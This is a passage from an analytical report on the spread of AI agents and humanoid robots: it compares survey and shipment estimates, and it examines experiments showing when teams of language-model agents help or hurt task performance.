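Surveys count companies rather than agents. Their results range from 15% to 62%, mainly because the questions differ. According to Blake, the highest figure comes from the accounting firm KPMG, which found that 62% of large companies were deploying agents. A Deloitte survey from late 2025, covered in Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026), was about AI experiments in general. Another Deloitte survey, covered by Инк, was about the coordinated use of several agents.

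| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, in Blake | large companies | deploying agents | 62% |
| McKinsey, in Tinkoff and colleagues | companies with revenue over $1 billion | scaling agents | 40%, up from 27% |
| McKinsey, in Tinkoff and colleagues | smaller companies | scaling agents | 22%, unchanged |
| Deloitte, in Help Net Security | more than 3,200 business and IT leaders | a significant share of AI experiments now in production | 25% |
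| Deloitte, in Инк | 501 executives | several agents in coordinated use at scale | about 15% |

A company with one agent answering customers' questions counts as having deployed agents, but it has no coordination problem yet. The 15% is therefore the most relevant figure for groups of agents. In that survey, another 43% were expanding their use of agents, and 42% were testing a small number.

Some results in these surveys support scepticism. Tinkoff and colleagues found no growth among smaller companies, and the share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The share who now report that AI shrank their workforce is also only about half the share who expected this in the previous year's survey.

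In the best-known sceptical forecast, the research firm Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Blake repeats the forecast and gives unclear value and governance failures as the main reasons. Like IDC's figure of one billion, Gartner's figure is a prediction, not a measurement. The number of projects can also still grow despite cancellations, because a company that starts ten projects and cancels four has six more than before.

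Some companies have become more cautious about letting agents act alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said their organisations let agents make certain changes to live systems with only automated checks, or planned to within a year. In August, 56% said so. A 19-point drop in one month is suspiciously large, and a different mix of respondents could explain part of it. The question also combined companies that already allow such changes with those that only plan to.

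Most of McKinsey's respondents plan to invest more, and 80% say AI has made them personally more productive, which is some evidence against the sceptics. The 80% figure is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. The spending plans matter more for the number of agents, since a company can run thousands of them for years before it knows whether they are worth the money. Overall, the surveys suggest fast growth in large companies and slow growth elsewhere.

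### Why robot makers sell more robots

Robots benefited from some of the same advances, but physical machines do not multiply as easily as programs. With a vision-language-action model, a developer can teach a robot a new task by collecting examples instead of programming each movement. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that Galbot, a Chinese start-up, has developed such models for factories and announced a successful test on battery maker CATL's production lines.

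A software company can start a copy of an agent in seconds, but setting up more robots to do the same job is still slow. AgiBot, a Shanghai company that sells more humanoids than any other, needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running and one to two weeks for each repeat of it, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The later setups were faster because they repeated the same job, so they do not show how fast the robots can learn a different one.

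Cheaper hardware should increase sales, but the evidence for falling prices is mixed. Unitree, AgiBot's main rival, increased its revenue by 56% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint's estimates imply that Unitree shipped about 11,000 humanoids in that time, twice as many as in all of 2025. Unless its other products sold badly, it must have cut prices or shifted its sales toward cheaper models. AgiBot's revenue per humanoid shipped was roughly 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) in both 2025 and the first half of 2026. This is only a rough guide to price, because the revenue includes anything else the company sells.

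Customers can also avoid the purchase price by renting. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* describes rental as an important way to get humanoids into live performances and automated shops. One rented robot can appear at many events, so shipment counts do not measure how many customers use humanoids.

China's industrial policy and suppliers largely explain why so much of the growth happened there. The country's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 places robotics at the centre of its industrial system, according to *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's worldwide association. Chinese factories already had about 2 million industrial robots and accounted for 54% of the world's annual installations. Humanoid makers can therefore buy parts locally and test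 their machines in nearby factories. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times.

Policy has probably created some of the demand as well. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that the industry at first relied on demonstration orders and pilot projects with policy backing, and that ordinary commercial use now sustains its growth. The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese customers accounted for over 85% of demand in the first half of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Recent US rules generally prevent new foreign-made models from getting the authorisation they need for import or sale, but do not affect models approved earlier.

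Labour shortages explain the growth in simpler robots better than the growth in humanoids. IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom* names staff shortages as a key reason companies buy professional service robots, a category that includes machines for moving goods. Consultants, including Roland Berger in *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), make the same case for humanoids, but most humanoids have not gone to factories and warehouses with vacancies.

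Many of these robots have gone to centres that produce training data. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but there was no similar supply of recorded robot movements, so companies and local governments set up centres where people guide robots through tasks and record the results. UBTECH, a listed humanoid maker in Shenzhen, reported deals worth over 1.1 billion yuan in 2025, including orders for robots for data-collection centres in Sichuan and Guangxi, according to Caixin's *Unitree Defends Robot Sales as Rival Claims Market Crown* (2026). Leju Robotics, another maker, also supplies such centres. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) puts the data collected in China at tens of thousands of hours.

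These purchases make the sales figures hard to interpret. Selling a robot to a data centre of this kind is a real sale, but the robot's job is to help make later robots useful. The purchases will look like an early investment if the models improve enough, but otherwise the demand will end when the centres have enough robots.

### Five million industrial robots, few of them driven by language models

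The best robot statistics cover industrial robots, most of which don't use language models. IFR (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and that the number in operation rose 9% to 5 million. There are now 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, and 1,066 per 10,000 in South Korea.

According to IFR's *World Robotics Industrial Robots*, IFR gets its data from nearly all industrial robot suppliers, either directly or through national associations. The installation figure is therefore close to a full count. The 5 million figure is less certain because IFR estimates how many older robots are still in use.

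Suppliers also sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, an increase of 24%. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics. The total covers only one year's sales, so it can't meaningfully be added to the 5 million robots in operation.

None of these totals shows how many robots use a language or vision-language-action model. IDC estimates that the Chinese market for industrial robots that use AI models to adapt to their surroundings, rather than repeat a program, was worth about 5.74 billion yuan (around $800 million) in 2025, but this does not measure the number of machines. Humanoids are the closest to an identifiable subset of robots that use such models, though a robot's shape does not prove how it is controlled. Even the highest estimates of humanoid numbers for 2025 are less than 3% of that year's combined industrial and professional service robots.

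### Six counts of humanoids

Research firms estimate humanoid robot shipments from what they learn about each maker. For 2025, Omdia estimated that roughly 13,000 were shipped worldwide (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*). Counterpoint estimated that 16,000 were installed, and IDC that about 18,000 were shipped. The China Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, an industry body quoted by CNMRA, put the total for Chinese makers alone at about 20,000.

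The gap between estimates widened in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports estimates by Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global alongside the alliance's claim of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a higher total from another industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100.

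| Who made the count | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | about 13,000 | none | world |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | over 22,000 | world |
| IDC | about 18,000 | none | world |
| Smart Analytics Global | none | about 19,100 | world |
| Scene Application Alliance | about 20,000 | over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Committee of 100 | none | over 40,000 | China |

Smart Analytics Global and the Committee of 100 both put Chinese manufacturers' share of the world market at about 97%, but their estimates of the number of robots differ by a factor of two.

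Most of the difference between Counterpoint's and Smart Analytics Global's totals comes from their estimates for the two biggest makers. Counterpoint estimates about 9,700 shipments for AgiBot and more than 7,000 for Unitree, compared with 8,400 and 5,900 at Smart Analytics Global. Those gaps account for about 2,400 of the roughly 2,900-robot difference. The higher Chinese totals are harder to explain. Global Times reports the committee's figure of 40,000 without saying what the committee counted as a humanoid or as a shipment. The lower estimates therefore deserve more trust, since they at least include figures for each maker.

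Analysts' shipment estimates can be wrong even for a prominent company. Omdia estimated that Unitree shipped 4,200 humanoids in 2025, but Unitree later reported more than 5,500, about 30% higher (Shen, 2026, *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*).

### Whether a robot on wheels is a humanoid

Unitree published its figure because of an argument over which company ranked first. In January 2026 AgiBot cited Omdia's ranking, which put it first for 2025 with about 5,170 robots. Unitree (2026) stressed that its own total covered only "pure humanoid robots", not its two-armed robots on wheels, and advised against adding different types together. The total included only robots that customers had received, and Unitree had produced over 1,000 more.

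AgiBot sells both types. According to Robotics Press' *AGIBOT Ranks #1 Global Humanoid Shipments 2025*, a minor source, about 3,588 of its robots in 2025 walked on two legs. If that is right, Unitree led by a wide margin in two-legged robots, and AgiBot's total depended on its other robots.

UBTECH also came first, using a third definition that counted only robots taller than 160 cm and excluded toys and remote-controlled machines. It sold 1,079 of these robots, the most in the world according to the Shenzhen government's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). But CGTN's *IDC report* (2026) credits AgiBot with 1,300 full-size humanoids in the same year, presumably under a looser definition.

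The definition of a humanoid will matter more as wheels become common. Of the new humanoid models launched in the first quarter of 2026, 20 had legs and 17 had wheels, according to the alliance's count in CNMRA. IDC expects wheeled humanoids to be the fastest-growing type. Wheels are cheaper than legs and steadier on a flat floor. A wheeled machine blocks a corridor just as a walking one does, so for coordination there is little reason to leave wheeled models out of the definition.

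### Who uses the humanoids

Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global disagree more about what customers use humanoids for. Counterpoint attributes over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to entertainment, performance, research and data production combined, 19% to service and guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial applications" at more than 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier.

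Different labels may explain much of this difference. Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and logistics categories add up to only 37% of shipments, so reaching 70% would mean reclassifying about a third of all shipments as commercial. The obvious candidates are robots that companies rent out to perform at events, since renting them out is a commercial use. Smart Analytics Global may have counted them this way, but TechRepublic's account emphasises factories and warehouses, which would leave a disagreement that labels don't explain.

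Other evidence favours Counterpoint's version. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments in 2025. Counterpoint's later figures, published on 4 December 2026, also support it. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), reports that makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, bringing the total for the first nine months of the year to over 38,000. Most of the increase came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Counterpoint analyst Ethan Qi said factory and warehouse deployments were still proofs of concept, and expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

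The mix of robots can change quickly. UBTECH's market share rose from 4.4% in the first half of the year to 19.8% in the third quarter, or from about 1,000 robots in six months to roughly 3,200 in three. A new line of lifelike robots for reception desks, tours and exhibitions contributed to the increase. These robots meet many people but few other robots, whereas a thousand humanoids in one group of parks share paths, chargers and crowds.

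### Brooks's objection to humanoids

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, doubts that such sales will lead to general-purpose workers. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that developers were training robots to use their hands mainly from video, which doesn't record touch, a sense people depend on heavily when they handle things. Language and image models succeeded because a lot of suitable data already existed, but nobody has a comparable amount of touch data. Brooks also warned that large walking robots are dangerous to stand near, because they need a lot of energy to stay upright and can hurt someone when they fall. He predicted that successful "humanoids" would eventually have wheels, and grippers instead of human-like hands.

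Manufacturers can reply that they are collecting the missing data, and that many of the jobs they now sell robots for, such as greeting visitors, need little dexterity. They are also building wheeled machines, a partial concession to Brooks. Shipment totals alone cannot settle the argument, because they count robots that perform at trade fairs as well as robots that assemble gearboxes. Smart Analytics Global is optimistic about factory use but does not expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a meaningful mass market within five years.

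### Comparing forecasts with shipments

Forecasts for 2026 can already be checked against nine months of shipments. I-Connect007's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* reported a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese production would grow 94%. By Counterpoint's count, worldwide shipments from January through September were already about 138% higher than in all of 2025, so TrendForce's forecast was too low unless production and shipments diverged widely. Counterpoint's forecast of over 50,000 shipments for the year requires about 12,000 more in the fourth quarter, fewer than in the third. Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 60,000 would require about 22,000 more by Counterpoint's count.

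AgiBot's own forecast looks much less likely to come true, which shows why makers' targets are poor evidence of how many robots there will be. In July it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. Counterpoint's market-share figures imply that it had shipped about 14,300 by the end of September, so it would have to ship over 25,000 in three months, far more than all makers together shipped in the previous quarter. Its shipments seem to have dipped slightly, from about 4,850 a quarter in the first half to 4,600 in the third quarter.

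The longer forecasts are extrapolations. IDC expects over 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030 and Smart Analytics Global expects about 500,000, which would require sales to almost double every year from 2025. IFR expects slower growth for ordinary industrial robots, about 7% a year, reaching more than 700,000 installations in 2028.

The IFR's figures for robot installations and sales are measurements based on suppliers' reports. The rise in humanoid shipments is an estimate, but every firm that compared the first half of 2026 with the same period a year earlier found that shipments had more than tripled. The agent surveys measure how many companies say they use agents. The figures of 25 million agents in 2025 and one billion in 2029 come from the same model, so the fortyfold increase is a forecast from an estimated starting point.

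## 2025 and 2026: tests of whether more agents do better work

Using more agents does not necessarily produce better work. In June 2025, two AI companies gave opposite advice, a day apart, on using several agents for one job. Anthropic described a research product built on a team of agents, while Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, advised developers against building such teams. Later experiments found that using more agents greatly improved results on some jobs and greatly worsened them on others, depending mostly on how interdependent the parts of the job were.

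### Anthropic and Cognition disagree

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator with several workers. The orchestrator reads the user's question, writes a plan and saves it outside its history, because the software cuts the history when it grows too long. It then starts three to five workers that search at the same time. Each worker has its own history, follows up on what it discovers and returns only its findings. The orchestrator combines these and decides whether to start more workers. A final agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

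On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by the larger Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by splitting up the search, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

Anthropic found that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Some of the team's 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from teamwork, and Anthropic's comparison does not separate the two.

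In early versions, the orchestrator also delegated badly, sometimes starting 50 workers for a simple question. When it gave the vague instruction to research "the semiconductor shortage", one worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's developers then wrote rules, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten only for complex research.

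Cognition objected that agents working in parallel make unstated decisions that can conflict. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a team copying the mobile game *Flappy Bird*. One worker misunderstands and draws the background in the style of *Super Mario*, while another makes a bird that moves wrongly. Giving both workers the full instructions and history prevents some of these mistakes, but workers who start at the same moment still cannot see each other's later choices, so the bird and the background may not match. Yan recommends a single agent that does everything in sequence, with a second model to summarise the history when it gets too long.

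The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic conceded that most programming was a poor fit for teams because it has fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points to an underlying difference, which is that research agents don't change anything the others use, whereas programming agents that edit the same files can interfere with each other. Willison, who had been sceptical about teams, wrote on 14 June that Anthropic's account had convinced him. However, Anthropic was describing its own product and had tested it on its own questions.

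### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, identified 14 ways in which teams of agents go wrong. Kim and colleagues, who build on this work, give its agreement score as 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which measures how often people classify cases the same way beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

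If two people would agree on half the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed on 94%.

The failures fall into three groups. Specification failures begin with the instructions or the design of the team, as with Anthropic's vague request about semiconductors. Misalignment between agents covers cases like the mismatched bird and background. In verification failures, a team delivers a wrong result because nobody checked it properly, for instance when an agent tests whether a program starts but not whether it totals an invoice correctly.

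The grouping is useful because each kind of failure needs a different repair. Clearer instructions won't help two agents that later make incompatible choices. But a list of failures can't show whether a single agent would have succeeded at the same task. That requires comparing one agent with several under equal conditions.

### 260 configurations on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues made that comparison using a single agent and the four topologies described earlier. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five arrangements on four benchmarks. On two more benchmarks they tested only eight, because Anthropic had withdrawn the ninth, which made 9 × 5 × 4 + 8 × 5 × 2 = 260 configurations in total. They kept the prompts and tools the same, normally gave teams three workers, and allowed the single agent more rounds of work to compensate for being alone.

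The average success rates for three of the five arrangements were:

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Workers with an orchestrator | Independent workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | analyse companies' filings and news | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | combine facts from several websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
| Workbench | office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
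| SWE-bench Verified | fix faults in real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | run a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| PlanCraft | craft objects in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

The best-known figures from this work, a gain of 80.8% and a loss of 70.0%, are relative changes. Scores rose from 34.9% to 63.1% on Finance Agent and fell from 56.8% to 17.0% on PlanCraft. Decentralised teams, whose members debate with each other, did slightly better than a single agent on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%) and Workbench (66.4%). Using a team changed performance by −0.3% on average across all benchmarks and topologies, which hides the large gains and losses on individual benchmarks.

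Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes by reading the agents' step-by-step records. On a financial question, one worker can research the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, without waiting for one another. A single agent ran its searches one after another and covered each subject thinly.

PlanCraft has a different structure. An agent can craft a diorite wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving six pieces of diorite onto a grid and crafting the wall. In the multi-agent version, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. But the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary, and the other two just added messages to read.

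### Overhead as a measured quantity

Designers had long assumed that coordination costs something. Kim and colleagues put a number on it by counting turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and response:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns

A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, while a centralised team needed 27.7, or 285% more. Independent workers needed 58% more turns than a single agent, decentralised teams 263% more, and hybrid teams 515% more, at 44.3 turns.

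Overhead does the most harm when the token budget is fixed. At the average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, a single agent has about 670 tokens for each turn, a centralised team about 170 and a hybrid team about 110. With so few tokens, an agent can report what it is doing but can't reason much about it. Performance on PlanCraft suffers particularly because each agent must keep track of materials and rules before it has anything worth reporting.

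The budgets may not have been as equal as this suggests. Kim and colleagues also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams. Since the two had almost the same overall success rate, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The most likely explanation is that the matched budgets counted tokens used for reasoning but not for messages. If so, the teams' losses are more striking, since the teams did no better with more computing.

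The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. For n agents, Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 24 turns for three agents and 109 for eight. Eight agents on the same 4,800 tokens would have 44 tokens per turn, roughly the length of this sentence and the one before it. The curve averages over very different topologies, and most of the teams behind it had three workers, so the value for eight is only a rough guide. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. This sits badly with Kim and colleagues' claim that reasoning gets too thin beyond three or four agents.

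They also argue that overhead does more damage when a task involves many tools, because an agent with a small share of the budget can't use them all properly. The evidence for this is weak, because decentralised teams beat the single agent on Workbench, the benchmark with the most tools.

### Why a good single agent leaves less for a team to add

Teams helped less on tasks that a single agent already did well. When a single agent succeeds 80% of the time, a team can improve on only 20% of tasks, compared with 70% when the agent succeeds 30% of the time. The overhead is the same either way. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to make results worse once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time.

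The threshold comes from an equation that predicts performance from the model, the task and the team. In the relevant part, the effect of enlarging the team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that point the equation predicts a gain from more agents, and above it a loss. The exact position is uncertain, since the data are compatible with any value from −0.074 to 0.155 in place of 0.040.

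The statistical support for saturation is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. All 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to resemble each other. In a stricter test that allows for this, the term that expresses saturation, the single agent's success rate combined with team size, has p = 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05 (p is the probability of seeing at least so strong a pattern if there were no real effect). Kim and colleagues cite a different result from this test as confirmation, p = 0.004 for the single agent's success rate alone, but that term mostly reflects that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

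The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though each combination was tested on only 20 tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. The orchestrator's poor result on Terminal-Bench supports this narrower claim, since it shows that a low score is not enough for a team to help.

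### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The 17.2 figure is the study's most quoted number and the easiest to misread. It cannot mean that independent workers fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent failed on about 53% of tasks. Independent workers failed on 63%, or 1.18 times as many.

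The larger number is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records. It is hard to interpret because, in their own classification of errors, Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures among independent workers, who don't coordinate. The ranking of topologies is more informative than the size of the numbers.

The ranking has a simple explanation. In the independent topology, nothing compared the workers' answers, so one worker's mistake went straight into the result. The test did not include majority voting, which does compare answers. An orchestrator reads all the reports before combining them and can notice that two disagree or that one leaves out an important fact. Such omissions affected 8.3% of cases in centralised teams, compared with 24.1% among independent workers. Hybrid teams had the most trouble with coordination,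 in 12.4% of cases, because their extra links give agents more chances to misunderstand a message or claim the same job.

### How far the predictions reach

The full equation explains about 37% of the variation in performance on configurations that Kim and colleagues held back from the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). The model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explain 36.0% without any measure of coordination, so overhead, message counts and error amplification add very little.

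The equation is better at choosing between topologies. It picked the best of the five in 87% of the held-back cases, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a choice based on the model's ability alone. But the held-back cases came from the same six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also tried the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0, using BrowseComp-Plus. For each model, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best.

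The newer models did fit the idea of saturation. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% of the tasks alone, and the best team improved on that by only 7%. The Gemini models succeeded on 36% and 34% alone and gained about 40% with teams. Newer models have since overtaken all those in the study, which affects the percentages more than the argument. As models improve, a single agent will be good enough for more tasks, but people will also give agents harder tasks for which one is not enough.

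### One budget spent in three ways

An example with invented numbers shows why the same team can help on one job and harm another. Suppose each arrangement may read up to 400,000 tokens, and each agent gets any given step right 95% of the time.

The divisible job is to find one figure in each of eight companies' reports, each 10,000 tokens long. A single agent reads the reports in order and rereads its history at every step, so it reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 20,000 at the second and 80,000 at the eighth. The total is 360,000 tokens, which leaves too few to check the figures again. If the agent gets each figure right 95% of the time, it gets all eight right 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

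Eight agents that take one report each read only 80,000 tokens in total and finish in about an eighth of the time. Without a checker, they also get all eight figures right 66% of the time. A checker that rereads every report adds another 80,000 tokens. If it catches four mistakes in five and the workers correct them, the error rate per figure drops from 5% to 1%, and all eight figures are right 92% of the time (0.99⁸).

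In the sequential job, each of eight steps produces 10,000 tokens of information that the later steps need. The single agent again reads 360,000 tokens and succeeds 66% of the time. A team with one agent per step has to hand over what happened so far, for example in a 2,000-token summary. If each summary has a 10% chance of omitting something essential, only 48% of jobs still have everything they need after seven handovers (0.9⁷), and errors in the steps themselves lower the team's success rate to 32%. Adding a checker that reads the same summaries raises it to 44%, because the checker catches most of those errors but can't detect what the summaries leave out.

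| | One agent | Eight with a checker | Eight without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible job: tokens read | 360,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| Divisible job: success | 66% | 92% | 66% |
| Sequential job: tokens read | 360,000 | 188,000 | 94,000 |
| Sequential job: success | 66% | 44% | 32% |

On the sequential job, the team has tokens left in its budget but no good way to use them. A checker that read the full history at every step would need 360,000 tokens on top of the workers' 94,000, and the total would exceed the budget. The workers could read the full history themselves, but the team would then use as many tokens as the single agent and finish no sooner, because each worker waits for the one before. The ranking is the same as on PlanCraft.

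The team's advantage on the divisible job depends partly on the software. A single agent that deleted each report after use would read far less, leaving it room to check its own work, but it would still take longer than the team.

### Eight agents and the cost per agent

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. As teams grew, the average number of tokens per agent fell at first, reached its minimum at eight agents for most applications, and then rose. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, known for arguing that adding people can make a project less productive.

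This does not mean that eight agents build an application most cheaply. The total number of tokens rose throughout, so the cheapest team by that measure was a single agent. The average per agent can fall simply because more agents share the fixed costs of a project. Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens for planning regardless of size, each agent uses 2,000 for its own work, and messages between agents cost 1,000 × n². The cost per agent is then

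64,000/n + 2,000 + 1,000 × n

The number of tokens used per agent is lowest with eight agents, at 18,000. But the eight agents use 144,000 tokens in total, while a single agent uses 67,000. A manager who chose eight agents for efficiency would pay more than twice as much for the same application.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure leaves out quality and speed, which they did not record in this part of the study. Eight agents might have built a better shop than one, or built it faster, and either could justify the price. The rise beyond eight still means that each additional agent added more to the bill than the average agent before it. All the runs used one model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the minimum could easily be at a different number of agents with another model or another way of dividing the work.

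A second experiment, by Wu and colleagues, did measure quality. They built a team of a coordinator and specialist agents that rarely communicate directly, and compared it with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code on five applications. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code 82.0%, which is close to a tie with so few applications. Both used about the same number of tokens. The team took 34% longer, mostly because of one application.

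### Large programming projects in 2026

In early 2026 several developers published programming projects that used many agents and appeared to contradict the warnings about large teams. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) mentions three of them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had agents build a web browser with about 200,000 lines of code. Anthropic's agents wrote about 100,000 lines for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. In the third project, agents ran more than 10,000 rounds of improvements to a program that trains language models.

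Yan points out that all three had a simple measure of success that a program could check. For the compiler, a test might check that a compiled program prints 12. An agent that changes the compiler can run thousands of such tests to learn whether it has broken anything, without asking the agents that wrote the rest. Automatic tests replace many of the messages that cause overhead, and they provide the checking that independent workers in Kim and colleagues' experiment lacked.

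Giving agents separate files helps in a similar way. If one agent works on a browser's text drawing and another on its page loading, they need to agree only on how the two parts exchange data, while two agents editing the same function have to agree on almost everything. Dividing the work by file also reduces handovers, because one agent can work on a part from the first draft until it passes its test. In the example above, going from seven handovers to one would raise the share of jobs that keep all their information from 48% to 90%.

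These projects are compatible with the controlled results, partly because they test something different. Kim and colleagues divided one budget among more agents, so each new agent left less for the others. A company that adds agents to a large project usually spends more too, and wants to know whether the extra work is worth the price. Overhead of several hundred per cent may be acceptable if the project finishes in a week instead of a year.

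The projects are still weak evidence that large teams do better work. In Yan's account, nobody ran a single agent on the same project with the same budget for comparison. The number of lines of code is a poor measure of software, since good programmers often solve a problem with fewer. Most commercial software also lacks a complete set of tests, and no program can determine whether customers will find a new payment page confusing.

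### One writer and several advisers

By April 2026 Cognition was selling teams of agents too. Yan reports that the successful ones let several agents read and advise but only one change the code. In the most common arrangement, one agent writes a change and another reviews it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, 58% of them severe. It works best without the writer's history, because it has less to read and doesn't adopt the writer's assumptions. This qualifies Yan's earlier advice to share all context, although the writer still uses its full history to decide which of the reviewer's findings are valid. A reviewer running on the same model as the writer may also miss some of the same bugs, and Yan doesn't say how many.

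At Cognition, a managing agent splits up larger jobs, starts other agents and combines their results. This took more work to get right than Yan expected. Managing agents gave overly detailed orders about code they had not read, and agents assumed that others had the same information they did. Workers also failed to pass on discoveries that affected other workers. Yan calls free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". Cognition sells the managed alternative, so it has an interest in this view, but his description of the failures matches what others have found.

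*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes experiments in which two programming agents share a job. Diyi Yang, the senior author, says the best agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs, and she blames a lack of social intelligence rather than of programming skill. The loss is much larger than the 2% to 15% that Kim and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that how a team divides the work matters a great deal.

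Better models may not fix this by themselves. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) tested eight widely used models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping a teammate and had been instructed to help. More capable models did not cooperate more reliably. Some agents lacked the skill to coordinate, and explicit rules for coordinating roughly doubled their performance. Others could have shared information but didn't, and a small reward for sharing helped them.

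In 2025 Yan expected good collaboration to "come for free" as agents got better at communicating with people. A year later he attributed the lack of communication between agents to their training, which had rarely required them to share information with each other. Epoch AI is more optimistic about how many tasks such training could help with. It believes that most economically relevant tasks can be divided among agents that only occasionally share information. If that is right, PlanCraft is an exception and Finance Agent is more typical, but six benchmarks are too few to tell.

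## 2024 to 2026: protocols, directories and identities for agents with different owners

The agents in a team share an operator, but an agent that hires a stranger's agent has to find it, learn whom it acts for, make sure they understand each other, hand over the work, pay, and check the result.

Suppose a dentist asks her agent to have a supplier's lamp delivered to her practice by five o'clock for no more than €15. Her agent hires the agent of a carrier it has never dealt with, and the carrier's agent sends a delivery robot. A receptionist could arrange this with two phone calls, but software agents need shared rules for every step. By late 2026, the rules for exchanging messages were well developed, but those for authority, payment and proof were much less so.

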